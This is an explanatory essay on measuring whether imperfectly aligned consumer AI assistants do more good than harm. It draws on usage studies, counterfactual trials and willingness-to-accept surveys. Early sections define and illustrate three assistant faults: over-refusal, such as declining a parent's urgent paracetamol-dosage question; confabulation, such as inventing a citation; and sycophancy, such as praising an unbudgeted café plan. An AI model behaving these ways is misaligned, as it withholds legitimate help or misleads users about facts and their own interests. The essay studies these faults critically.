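# Measuring the net benefit or harm of imperfectly aligned consumer AI assistants

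## What people use AI assistants for, and three ways they go wrong

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational product that a company offers to the public and that runs on a language model, a program that produces text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is probably the largest, and others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask these products for help with homework, cover letters, rashes, recipes and breakups, and much of the help is good. But assistants sometimes make things up, flatter the user, or refuse ordinary requests. Whether the good outweighs the harm depends partly on these faults and partly on what people are doing when they encounter them.

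ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reports more than 700 million weekly users by the end of July 2025, around a tenth of the world's adults, who sent some 18 billion messages a week. The number of people is somewhat lower, since one person can hold two accounts. A Brazilian news report, Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026), gives 905 million weekly users at the end of March 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published that August, reports more than 1 billion people but doesn't specify the period over which they were counted.

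People usually type a message to an assistant and receive a text reply. Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages in training the model that produces these replies. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it to produce good responses, for instance by giving it ideal answers to imitate or by rewarding replies that a second model grades highly. This second stage typically adds safety constraints, which steer the assistant away from harmful or dangerous replies.

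Alignment means the fit between what a system does and what its users need from it. An imperfectly aligned assistant is a useful product, not a hostile one, whose behaviour departs from those needs in known ways. No developer can write down "what this person needs" as a number to train on, so developers train on stand-ins, such as the likely next word, a grader's score or the absence of dangerous content. A stand-in can match what the person needs nearly all of the time and still differ from it in some cases. The three faults below look a lot like such cases, though each probably has more than one cause.

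### Confabulation, sycophancy and over-refusal

Confabulation, which many researchers call hallucination, is a false or invented statement that an assistant presents as fact. For example, a student might ask for a source on medieval grain prices and get an author, a journal and a page range for an article that doesn't exist. A model that has learned what references look like can produce a plausible one whether or not a real source exists. Lying requires asserting something you don't believe in order to deceive, but confabulation doesn't. Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed, but the student is misled either way, so the definition depends on the statement and not the motive. A guess that the assistant labels as a guess doesn't count, even if it turns out wrong.

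Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. An assistant is sycophantic if, for example, a user describes a plan to put their savings into a café, with no lease and no budget, and it calls the plan bold and inspired. A polite assistant can still point out, kindly, that there is no budget. A rough way to tell sycophancy from politeness is to imagine the user presenting the same plan as a stranger's and asking for a frank opinion. The original response was sycophantic if the assistant's assessment would change, and merely polite if only its tone would.

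Over-refusal means declining a request that the assistant could have answered safely and well, or hedging the answer until it is useless. For example, a parent whose toddler has got into the medicine cabinet asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a small child, and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss overdoses. It could have told the parent to call the poison line now and explained why the amount matters. Refusal is justified when someone asks for a way to poison a person without leaving a trace, because any helpful answer would itself be harmful. Many real requests fall between these two cases, because the assistant sees only the words and not the person typing them. Over-refusal differs from abstention, which is saying "I don't know" instead of giving an answer.

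### What people ask for

The best-known evidence on use is the study by Chatterji and colleagues. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software stripped out names and other identifying details, and a language model then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, with up to ten earlier messages for context. No researcher read any of it. To check the sorting, they compared the model's labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from people who had agreed to share them. (A separate sample of about 1.58 million messages came from some 130,000 users and served mainly for the analysis of education and occupation.)

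Three topics made up about 77% of use: practical guidance (roughly 29%), seeking information (24%) and writing (24%). Practical guidance is advice fitted to the person, such as a training plan for a particular runner, while information should be the same for everybody, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Tutoring and teaching, which count as guidance, made up 10.2% of all messages. About two-thirds of writing requests asked the assistant to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user had supplied.

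Some uses that get a lot of press made up a small share of ChatGPT messages. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. An earlier estimate ranked therapy and companionship first among all uses, but it was based on online posts and articles that its author gathered by hand, and Chatterji and colleagues think it is unrepresentative. Even 1.9% is around 50 million messages a day at ChatGPT's June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion. These shares don't apply to every assistant. Research on Claude cited by Chatterji and colleagues found that about a third of work-related conversations involved programming.

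The other main result is that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, mostly because existing users changed their habits rather than because new users differed. Non-work covers more than leisure. The model that sorted the messages judged whether each one seemed related to "work/employment", so the non-work share presumably includes a good deal of homework, along with questions about taxes and sick children.

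OpenAI now publishes ongoing updates to these numbers under the name Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers individuals' free and paid plans from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the underlying files, which are based on a million messages a month from adults. The table compares Rijo's figures, and the information-seeking figures from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, with those from the 2025 study.

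| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | Chatterji and colleagues, mid-2025 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 24% | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Technical help (code, maths, data) | about 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | just over 7% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, any topic | 27% | 51.6% | 32.2% |

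The 27% and 32% in the bottom row come from two series that don't match even where they overlap, so the increase shouldn't be read as a recovery in work use. Information seeking in June 2025 is 18.3% in Signals but 24% in the paper, although both use the same instructions for sorting messages. Search Engine Journal found no explanation in OpenAI's release. One possible cause is sampling, because the paper took one message per conversation, so a quick look-up counted as much as an hour of tutoring. Each new version of Signals also revises earlier months. Within Signals, work use has fallen by nearly 20 percentage points in just over two years, which agrees with the paper on the direction of the trend, if not the level. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of consumer use is unrelated to work.

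The mix of users has changed too. Rijo reports that the share of messages from users aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from those aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

This mix affects the balance of benefit and harm because each fault is probably more common in some uses than in others. Confabulation is likely to do more of its damage in information seeking and practical guidance, which together make up nearly half of messages, because people who ask for a fact often can't check the answer, while people who ask for a tighter version of their own letter can see fairly quickly whether it got worse. Sycophancy can occur only when users bring something of their own, such as a draft, a plan or a grievance. Over-refusal is probably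 concentrated in medicine, law and sex, but OpenAI's published topics are too broad to isolate those. These expectations follow from the definitions of the faults, and the evidence on how often assistants actually err is separate.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

A few studies use conversations from other sources, and their findings partly disagree. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 37,845 WildChat conversations with metadata placing them in Australia. They classed 61.1% as work-related, compared with 37.3% in the Signals data they used for comparison. They also classed 74.8% as "doing", where the user wants the assistant to produce something rather than asking for information or expressing a feeling, compared with 39.8% in the Signals data.

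Ma and colleagues see signs of a local profile in this, but warn that the comparison is only descriptive. It seems more likely that WildChat attracts unusual users, since it gives people free access to a chatbot if they agree to have their transcripts collected. When Ma and colleagues labelled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of several other countries, the share for work was also above the Signals figure in every country (40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 83.8% for China). Persian accounts for 11.3% of the "Australian" conversations, which would be unlikely in an ordinary sample of Australians. Ma and colleagues also include academic tasks in their description of work, so an essay can count as work.

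For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used a crowdsourcing site to pay 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Between 55% and 64% of use in each country was personal. Coursework and work were about equally common, at very roughly a fifth each, so whether most use counts as "productive" depends heavily on whether a researcher includes studying. The participants are a convenience sample. Two-thirds are men, and all of them do small paid tasks online. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella expect that office workers would show more work use.

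Their study also shows detail within categories that OpenAI's scheme does not subdivide. They grouped conversations by content, without fixed labels, and found health and wellness in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, current affairs in Nigeria, and religious questions in both Nigeria and Pakistan. Conversations in which people mainly express themselves grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in all four countries. Sycophancy could plausibly matter most in these conversations, and the 1.9% figure for relationships and personal reflection gives little indication of how common they are.

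*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analyzes 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, and schooling plays an even larger role there. It was the leading use for most users in 66.7% of countries, and more so in poorer ones, while leisure use rose with national income. The sample deliberately excludes people with fewer than five conversations, and the data are two years old. Still, the results suggest that the tutoring share in ChatGPT's worldwide totals, which partly reflect heavy users in rich countries, may understate how much people in poorer countries use AI to study.

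### What a record of use leaves out

Chatterji and colleagues give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a non-work message. The data count it toward the total and toward a topic, but they don't record the facts that determine whether the exchange helped anybody: whether the reply was correct or confabulated, whether the person tried the ice, and whether they would otherwise have searched the web, asked a pharmacist or done nothing. Exame similarly notes that a July 2026 OpenAI study of more than 800,000 work messages did not measure whether anyone used the output, how good it was or whether an expert reviewed it.

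Growth in use doesn't fill the gap. OpenAI reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. They may be coming back because the answers help, or out of habit, or because it is pleasant to hear that one's café plan is inspired. (What people would demand in payment to stop is better evidence of value, with problems of its own.)

The 2025 study comes closest to measuring quality with a model that looked for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. By July 2025, interactions rated good outnumbered those rated bad by more than four to one. Self-expression had the highest ratio of any topic, at over seven to one, while technical help had a ratio of only 2.7 to one. Broken code fails in front of the user, who then complains, while bad personal advice may take months to go wrong, so this gap doesn't show that ChatGPT is better at talking about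 feelings than at fixing code. The measure also misses confabulations that users believe, since they have no reason to object, and it would count successful flattery as a good interaction. It should do better at detecting over-refusal, since people notice when they don't get an answer.

The largest of these datasets also belong to the companies whose products are being assessed. Most of the 2025 study's authors worked at OpenAI, and Daepp is at Microsoft. The companies therefore choose what to count and what to leave out, although that doesn't make the numbers wrong, and some of them are unflattering. Both the 2025 study and Signals omit people under 18 and anyone who opted out of having their messages used to train future models. The 2025 study also dropped conversations that users had deleted. Someone looking for harm would want to check teenagers' conversations and deleted ones first.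 Outsiders can download the Signals totals but not the underlying messages, so they can't do a fresh analysis, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out. Chatterji and colleagues published most of the instructions they gave the sorting model, which anyone can try on public conversations, but they chose not to disclose the instructions for the satisfaction measure.

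## Net benefit depends on what people would otherwise do

Whether an assistant did somebody any good depends on how things would have gone without it, which records of use don't show. Net benefit is therefore a difference, added up over everyone the assistant affects:

$$\text{net benefit} = \sum_{i} \left( Y_i^{\text{with}} - Y_i^{\text{without}} \right)$$

Here *i* indexes people, including those who never use the assistant, such as a friend who receives a letter it wrote. *Y* is that person's outcome over a stated period, measured in a unit that works for everybody, though finding such a unit is a separate problem. The "without" term is the counterfactual, meaning what the same person would have done without the assistant and how it would have turned out. Nobody can observe both terms for one person at one time. A randomised trial instead compares average outcomes between people given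 the assistant and people given an alternative, but somebody has to choose the alternative.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 100 gardeners find brown spots on their tomato plants and ask an assistant what to do. They then harvest an average of 6 kg each, counting a few who lost their crop because the assistant made up a remedy.

| What the gardener would otherwise have done | Harvest without the assistant | Harvest with it | Difference |
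|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 kg | 6 kg | +3 kg |
| Searched the web | 5.5 kg | 6 kg | +0.5 kg |
| Asked a neighbour who has grown tomatoes for 30 years | 8 kg | 6 kg | −2 kg |

The assistant gives the same replies, including the same errors, in every row. If 50 of the gardeners would have done nothing, 30 would have searched and 20 would have asked the neighbour, the assistant increases the total harvest by 125 kg of tomatoes. In a village where 10 would have done nothing, 30 would have searched and 60 would have asked the neighbour, it reduces the total harvest by 75 kg.

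### Three comparisons that people mix up

"Are assistants good for people?" can mean "Are people better off with an assistant than without one?" The table makes this comparison, which is the relevant one for judging whether the product as a whole helps.

Others may want to compare a flawed assistant with a less flawed one. If a developer removed the invented remedies and the average harvest rose to 6.5 kg, this would add 50 kg per 100 gardeners in either village, but the second village would still be 25 kg worse off than without the assistant. So fixing a fault can be well worthwhile in a product that already does more good than harm, and may still leave another product doing more harm than good.

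Another comparison is between one more use and one fewer. The gardener's first question might save the crop, while the ninth, asked for reassurance, might add nothing or lead them to spray something unnecessarily. An assistant can have a large average benefit per user even if the last half-hour of daily use does harm. This comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to cut down, and for a company deciding whether to nudge people to keep chatting.

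People often cite evidence about one of these comparisons as if it applied to another. For instance, a trial of a flattering chatbot against a blunter one can measure the effect of reducing flattery, but it can't show that people would be better off with no chatbot.

### Tappin's argument

Ben Tappin, who researches persuasion, starts from this last confusion in his essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026). He criticizes a prominent study of sycophancy for comparing chatbots with each other and with strangers on the internet. He argues that the average user would more likely turn to a spouse or a friend, who may flatter them too.

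Tappin's general argument is that using a chatbot has an effect only relative to some alternative, because an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The alternatives vary in quality, from talking to a sympathetic spouse to brooding alone. The same chatbot, giving the same replies, can therefore be harmful, neutral or helpful, depending on what it is compared with. Similarly, he notes, the same drug can work better than a placebo but worse than the existing treatment.

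He adds that no counterfactual is correct for every purpose, but that the correct one for learning what chatbots are doing to individuals and society is whatever people would have been doing otherwise.

The first premise is close to a definition, and Tappin says it isn't new. The second is empirical, and his cases matter because the argument would be true but not very important if the realistic alternatives were all about equally good. The choice between them would then change the size of the effect but hardly ever its sign.

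A company that could cheaply remove a fault should still be held responsible for it, even if its users' friends give worse advice. As far as I can tell from its logic, Tappin's argument doesn't excuse the company, because the company is choosing between two versions of its product, and the friends' advice isn't part of that comparison.

The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. It bans manipulative techniques that lead people to a harmful decision "they would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" refers to.

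### Loneliness: a stranger, YouTube or nothing

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that best fits the argument, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with a friendly chatbot built on GPT-3, texting an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. A fifth group chatted with the bot believing it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

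| How they spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatting with the bot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The change with the chatbot was 11.7 points better than with doing nothing, 3.7 points better than with YouTube, and about the same as with the stranger. The size of the benefit here clearly depends on the alternative, but the chatbot was not clearly worse than any of the three.

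The gap with YouTube deserves little trust. The tests that De Freitas and colleagues report for these scores compare each group with itself, and a significant drop in one group next to a not-quite-significant drop in another doesn't show that the two drops differ. The groups were small and started from different levels. The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check that came after the activity, and Tappin warns that dropping people on the basis of such questions can bias a result. (The findings pointed the same way when they put those people back in.)

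In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 version of the bot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. On four of the seven days, the chatbot users were significantly less lonely just after their chat than the other group. But loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and the journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) calls the reductions "momentary".

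In a longer trial, *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks either texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person were less lonely on day 15, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, although it did ease negative mood.

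The two trials' results are compatible, since a chat may make someone feel better that evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. The period *Y* covers matters as much as the alternative. The paper on the student trial suggests that a chatbot might help isolated people, such as some of the elderly, more than students surrounded by potential friends. Neither trial compared the chatbot with an evening with friends or family, the alternative that people worry about most.

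Both bots were also companions, built to be caring, whereas most consumer assistants are not. De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with a formal, task-focused assistant on the same underlying model. Among 1,381 people, 15 minutes with the companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and 15 minutes with the formal assistant lowered it by 2.1. A bot that could do only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion left it about the same. ChatGPT as people use it is warmer than the formal assistant, so its effect probably falls between those of the formal assistant and the companion.

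### Therabot and the waiting list

Dartmouth researchers trained the chatbot Therabot on expert-written therapy dialogues. Its trial shows how a control group can affect the main reported result, although Therabot isn't a consumer assistant. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

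The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that depression scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list, so the effect relative to waiting is 3.5 points. Clinicians count a drop of 5 points as a meaningful improvement for a patient. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, but only with the help of whatever also improved the scores of people on the waiting list.

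Even 3.5 may overstate the benefit, or at least apply only when the alternative is a waiting list. Tappin cites research suggesting that waiting lists can make symptoms worse, because it is stressful to know that help exists but not be able to get it yet. The people on this list improved, but they might have improved more if they hadn't been told they were waiting.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree "comparable to working with a mental health professional". This finding reflects how users rated their relationship with the bot. No group in the trial saw a therapist instead, so the trial can't show that Therabot works as well as therapy. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison of the two.

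Some people, though, would otherwise be on a waiting list. The Mental Elf quotes the head of a British mental health trust as saying that people wait over a year for psychological therapy. The trial estimates the benefit to these people fairly well, provided the bot is supervised as it was in the trial, where staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

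### Learning facts: nothing, a search engine or an expert

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help, then asked them about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, and about as much as Google users.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison in Britain. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Research moved beliefs towards the truth by 0.26 on the scale of the statistical model. The chatbot group's improvement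 differed from the search group's by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

The title claims a bit more than this supports. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To establish that chatbots and search are equally good, the whole interval would have to fall within that range, but theirs extends past both ends. The data are consistent with chatbots being anywhere from worse by about a third of the benefit of doing research at all to better by half of it. Chatbot users did finish sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8. If users gain the same knowledge either way, the chatbot's net benefit in this setting is about two minutes saved.

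Two groups can also have similar overall scores but perform differently on individual tasks. In the early experiment *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), the two groups scored 8.55 and 8.77 overall, but ChatGPT users did significantly better on a simple fact-finding task and significantly worse on a fact-checking task.

Results are mixed when chatbots are compared with experts. Tappin describes a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots with scientific texts from bodies such as the World Health Organization. People who used the chatbot sometimes ended up with beliefs that were at least as accurate, and sometimes with less accurate ones. He also cites an experiment on news headlines in which fact-checks by an early ChatGPT model helped people less than fact-checks researchers had designed by hand. *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports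 that ChatGPT was good at flagging false headlines but didn't consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones.

In real data, this is where the net effect comes closest to switching between benefit and harm. But few people with a question about the climate would otherwise read a scientific report, so by Tappin's own standard the search engine is usually the fairer comparison. Most of these studies also used older models, often without web access, and current assistants may do better.

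### Finding out what assistants replace

Together, the cases support Tappin's claim about size better than his claim about sign. To estimate net benefit, researchers also need to know what assistants replace and for whom, and there is little evidence on either. Tappin mentions web-traffic data showing that people click through to websites less often when an AI summary appears, but such data miss anything that happens offline, such as a conversation with a neighbour. Surveys can ask about offline activity, but people are poor at remembering what they did and worse at predicting what they would have done. He suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, which has used time diaries, repeated prompts during the day and experiments that pay people to stop using it.

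Randomisation doesn't fully solve this problem. Outside a trial, people choose when to open an assistant, and those who do so at 3 a.m. may have worse alternatives than the average trial participant. People also shape their conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of researchers assigning a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. The two will have very different conversations, so the trial identifies the effect of being assigned to the chatbot, but identifying the effect of what it wrote requires further assumptions.

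The alternatives are also changing as people adopt AI. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also ran its queries through search engines, and Google showed an AI summary for all but three. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Google may therefore still be reading a language model's answer. Tappin adds that the friend they would otherwise have called may be busy talking to a chatbot too.

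This can make an assistant look better without helping anyone. Suppose so many gardeners in the second village switch to the assistant that nobody asks the neighbour for advice any more, and he moves away. Without the assistant, the 60 gardeners who would have asked him would now search the web instead, so the assistant's net benefit rises from −75 kg to +75 kg, even though every gardener still harvests 6 kg. An experiment that took the assistant away from a few gardeners would correctly show that they do worse without it, but would not show that the village grew more tomatoes before the assistant arrived.

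## What users would have to be paid to give up AI assistants

The gardeners' harvest could be measured in kilograms, but most uses of an assistant have no such convenient unit, so economists usually measure their value in money. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up a good for a stated time. Someone who would go without ChatGPT for a month for $30, but not for $29, has a WTA of $30 a month. This method avoids some of the difficulty with counterfactuals, because researchers don't have to find out what each user would do instead. Users consider their own alternatives, such as a search engine or a neighbour who grows tomatoes, and put a price on the difference as they see it.

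WTA estimates consumer surplus, the value users get from a good beyond what they pay for it. If a $20 monthly subscription is worth $50 a month to someone, their surplus is $30. They would accept $30 a month to give it up, because they would also save the $20 fee. For a free product, the surplus is the whole value.

Researchers could instead ask for willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to get an assistant. People generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so willingness to accept (WTA) tends to give larger numbers. Economists usually prefer WTA for things people already have, such as free chatbots.

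### From one yes or no to $172 billion

The main estimate for AI comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They surveyed American adults in July 2025 and March 2026 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. After excluding anyone who had never used generative AI, they had 1,491 usable responses in the first survey and 1,908 in the second. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a single sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Nobody received the money or lost access.

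A single answer reveals very little. A person who refuses $50 might hold out for $51 or for $5,000. But random offers make the groups comparable, so the share of people who refuse each sum gives one point on a demand curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit curve to these answers, which is a standard choice for yes-or-no data:

$$\Pr(\text{accept } p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln p)}}$$

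Here *p* is the offer in dollars, α sets how willing people are overall, and β sets how fast acceptance rises as the offer grows. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, which works out as $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to the highest offer:

$$\text{mean WTA} = \int_0^{500} \Pr(\text{refuse } p)\, dp$$

The area equals the mean WTA because people refuse every offer below their own WTA. Someone with a WTA of $80 refuses every offer below $80 and so adds 80 to the area, and averaging over everyone gives the mean. Anyone who would refuse $500 counts as having a WTA of exactly $500, even if their actual WTA is higher.

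Multiplying the monthly mean by the number of users and by twelve gives a yearly total. The number of users is the population aged 18 to 64 multiplied by a separate survey's estimate of the share who use generative AI.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

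The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in its table of results but $2.27 in two places in the text. The median more than tripled or roughly quintupled, depending on which figure is right.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks these estimates, puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. Its method for splitting the growth into parts, applied to the table, attributes about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase to higher valuations, about $20 billion to new users and the rest to the combination of the two. From March to July 2026, individual valuations fell slightly, so the total rose only because there were more users.

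Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025, and conclude that most of the value goes to users rather than the companies. The revenue figure is a forecast from July 2025, but actual revenue would have to be about twelve times higher to equal their total.

### How much rests on a minority

Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11, but the mean is $124.50 because some people value the tools much more highly. Of those offered $500, 12% refused. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the mean (0.12 × $500), nearly half, or about $83 billion of the yearly total. If the offers were evenly spread, only about 270 people were offered $500, and about 33 of them refused.

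The fitted curve gives this group even more weight. The published mean and median imply a β of about 0.41, which sets the curve's shape. On that curve, about 17% of users refuse $500, rather than the observed 12%, and those 17% account for about $87 of the mean. The curve therefore fits badly at the point that affects the total most, which may make the mean too high.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the $500 limit as conservative, because it ignores any value above that. It does, but the curve is so flat that without a limit the mean would be infinite. The size of the estimate therefore depends a good deal on the highest offer the researchers decided to make. The same curve gives very different answers with other limits:

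| Highest value counted | Mean WTA per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $89 billion |
| $500, as in the paper | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, since nobody got an offer of $1,000. But no row is obviously the right one.

Multiplying the number of users by the median instead of the mean gives about $16 billion a year, not much more than the revenue figure. That is what the total surplus would be if every user valued AI as much as the median user does. It isn't a better estimate of the actual total, which is the mean times the number of users and should include a programmer who would really lose $500 a month without an assistant.

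The difference matters for weighing benefit against harm. If assistants did every user $12 of unnoticed harm a month, the yearly total would fall by about $17 billion and still look very large, but more than half of users would be worse off with an assistant than without one.

In the survey, regular users' median valuation is about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users, after adjusting for other characteristics. People who use AI for work have valuations about $9 higher, and having a paid subscription adds only about $3. Almost half of respondents use AI in their jobs, and the offer covered every AI tool, so some of those who refused may have been concerned about how their employer would react. Their refusals would then reflect a real benefit of AI at work, which is not quite the same as the value of a consumer assistant.

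The typical user's valuation and the estimated total surplus were even further apart in the early data. A smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of $0.52, yet Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the 2024 surplus at roughly $97 billion in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

### Hypothetical offers and online samples

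Survey respondents can easily turn down a hypothetical $100 because they lose no real money by refusing it. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, and it usually makes stated values too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that any bias is probably present in every survey, so changes over time are more informative than the level. That seems reasonable for the trend, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to compare the $172 billion figure with an estimate of harm.

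A study that did pay people provides a rough check on the hypothetical survey. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited ChatGPT users on Prolific for a deactivation experiment, a randomised trial that pays some existing users to stop using a product. Of the 7,900 people screened, 2,895 (37%) were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week, although the wording leaves it unclear whether all 7,900 answered that question. That is about $173 a month, which roughly 75% of users would accept according to the curve from the hypothetical survey.

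This comparison can't show how large the bias from hypothetical answers is, because the two groups were offered different deals. Participants in the trial also had to install a browser extension that blocked assistants and fill in surveys for weeks, and some may have refused because of that. Taken at face value, the result would mean that hypothetical answers make people look too willing to give up AI, whereas the usual worry is that they make people look too reluctant. The comparison gives no sign that using real money would sharply lower the valuations.

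*LifeVal* (2026) tests stated values against outside measures. Its survey measured what people would pay for AI help with everyday activities, such as using legal services, and compared the ranking with measures like household spending and the wages of people who do that work. The match was only moderate, with an R² of about 0.4, meaning that the outside measures account for around 40% of the variation. Some mismatch is reasonable, since a lawyer's fee is not the same as the value of a chatbot's help with a lease. *PRISM-X* (2026) used real stakes by having participants bid for a weekly chatbot subscription, knowing that a high enough bid could get them access at cost price.

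The survey's sample may also be unrepresentative. People who do online studies for money probably use AI more than most, and they may also be more willing to accept a small payment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from elsewhere, so an enthusiastic sample couldn't inflate the user count, but heavy users could still be overrepresented. About 44% of respondents said they used AI regularly, and a quarter had a paid subscription, which seems high for products that most people use for free. On the other hand, the total leaves out children and users over 64.

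### Errors users can't see, and habit

Willingness to accept (WTA) measures what people think they would lose by giving up an assistant. If the assistant invents a drug interaction and the user believes it, the answer seems as useful as a true one, and the user may ask for more money to give up the assistant. Flattery can raise the amount directly. Benefits can go unnoticed too, but invented facts and flattery are particularly hard for users to notice.

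Respondents who used AI for seeking information had significantly higher valuations, while those who used it for writing did not. Information seeking is where people are least able to check what they get, so part of the surplus may come from answers whose quality users can't judge. (It could also just be that good answers are worth a lot.)

Experience may correct users' valuations only partly. Someone who has caught an assistant inventing a reference will trust it less and want less money to give it up. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) tested something close to this in an experiment where participants chose whether to rely on AI systems without knowing which ones were bad. Participants adjusted in the right direction over time, but not far enough. They used AI too much when bad systems were common and too little when bad systems were rare. Hidden quality can therefore make valuations too high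 or too low. Feedback reduces the error, but for much of what people ask assistants, they get no feedback or get it months later.

Predicting what your own month without AI would be like is also hard. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and probably few of them had allowed for this when they considered the price.

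Habit also affects how much people would have to be paid. People who have drafted every email with an assistant for two years would find the first week without one annoying and would want compensation for that, but some of the annoyance comes from having grown used to it. If they had never used one, they might write emails perfectly well and miss nothing. The median rose from $0.52 to $11.48 in about fifteen months, which could reflect better models, growing dependence, or both.

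If people value assistants mostly out of habit, they should want them less after a break. Zhao and colleagues followed their participants for two weeks after the experiment. Those who had given up AI for two weeks during the experiment reported using it less afterward than the comparison group did, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the difference was small and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence for habit, and two weeks without AI may be too short to break one.

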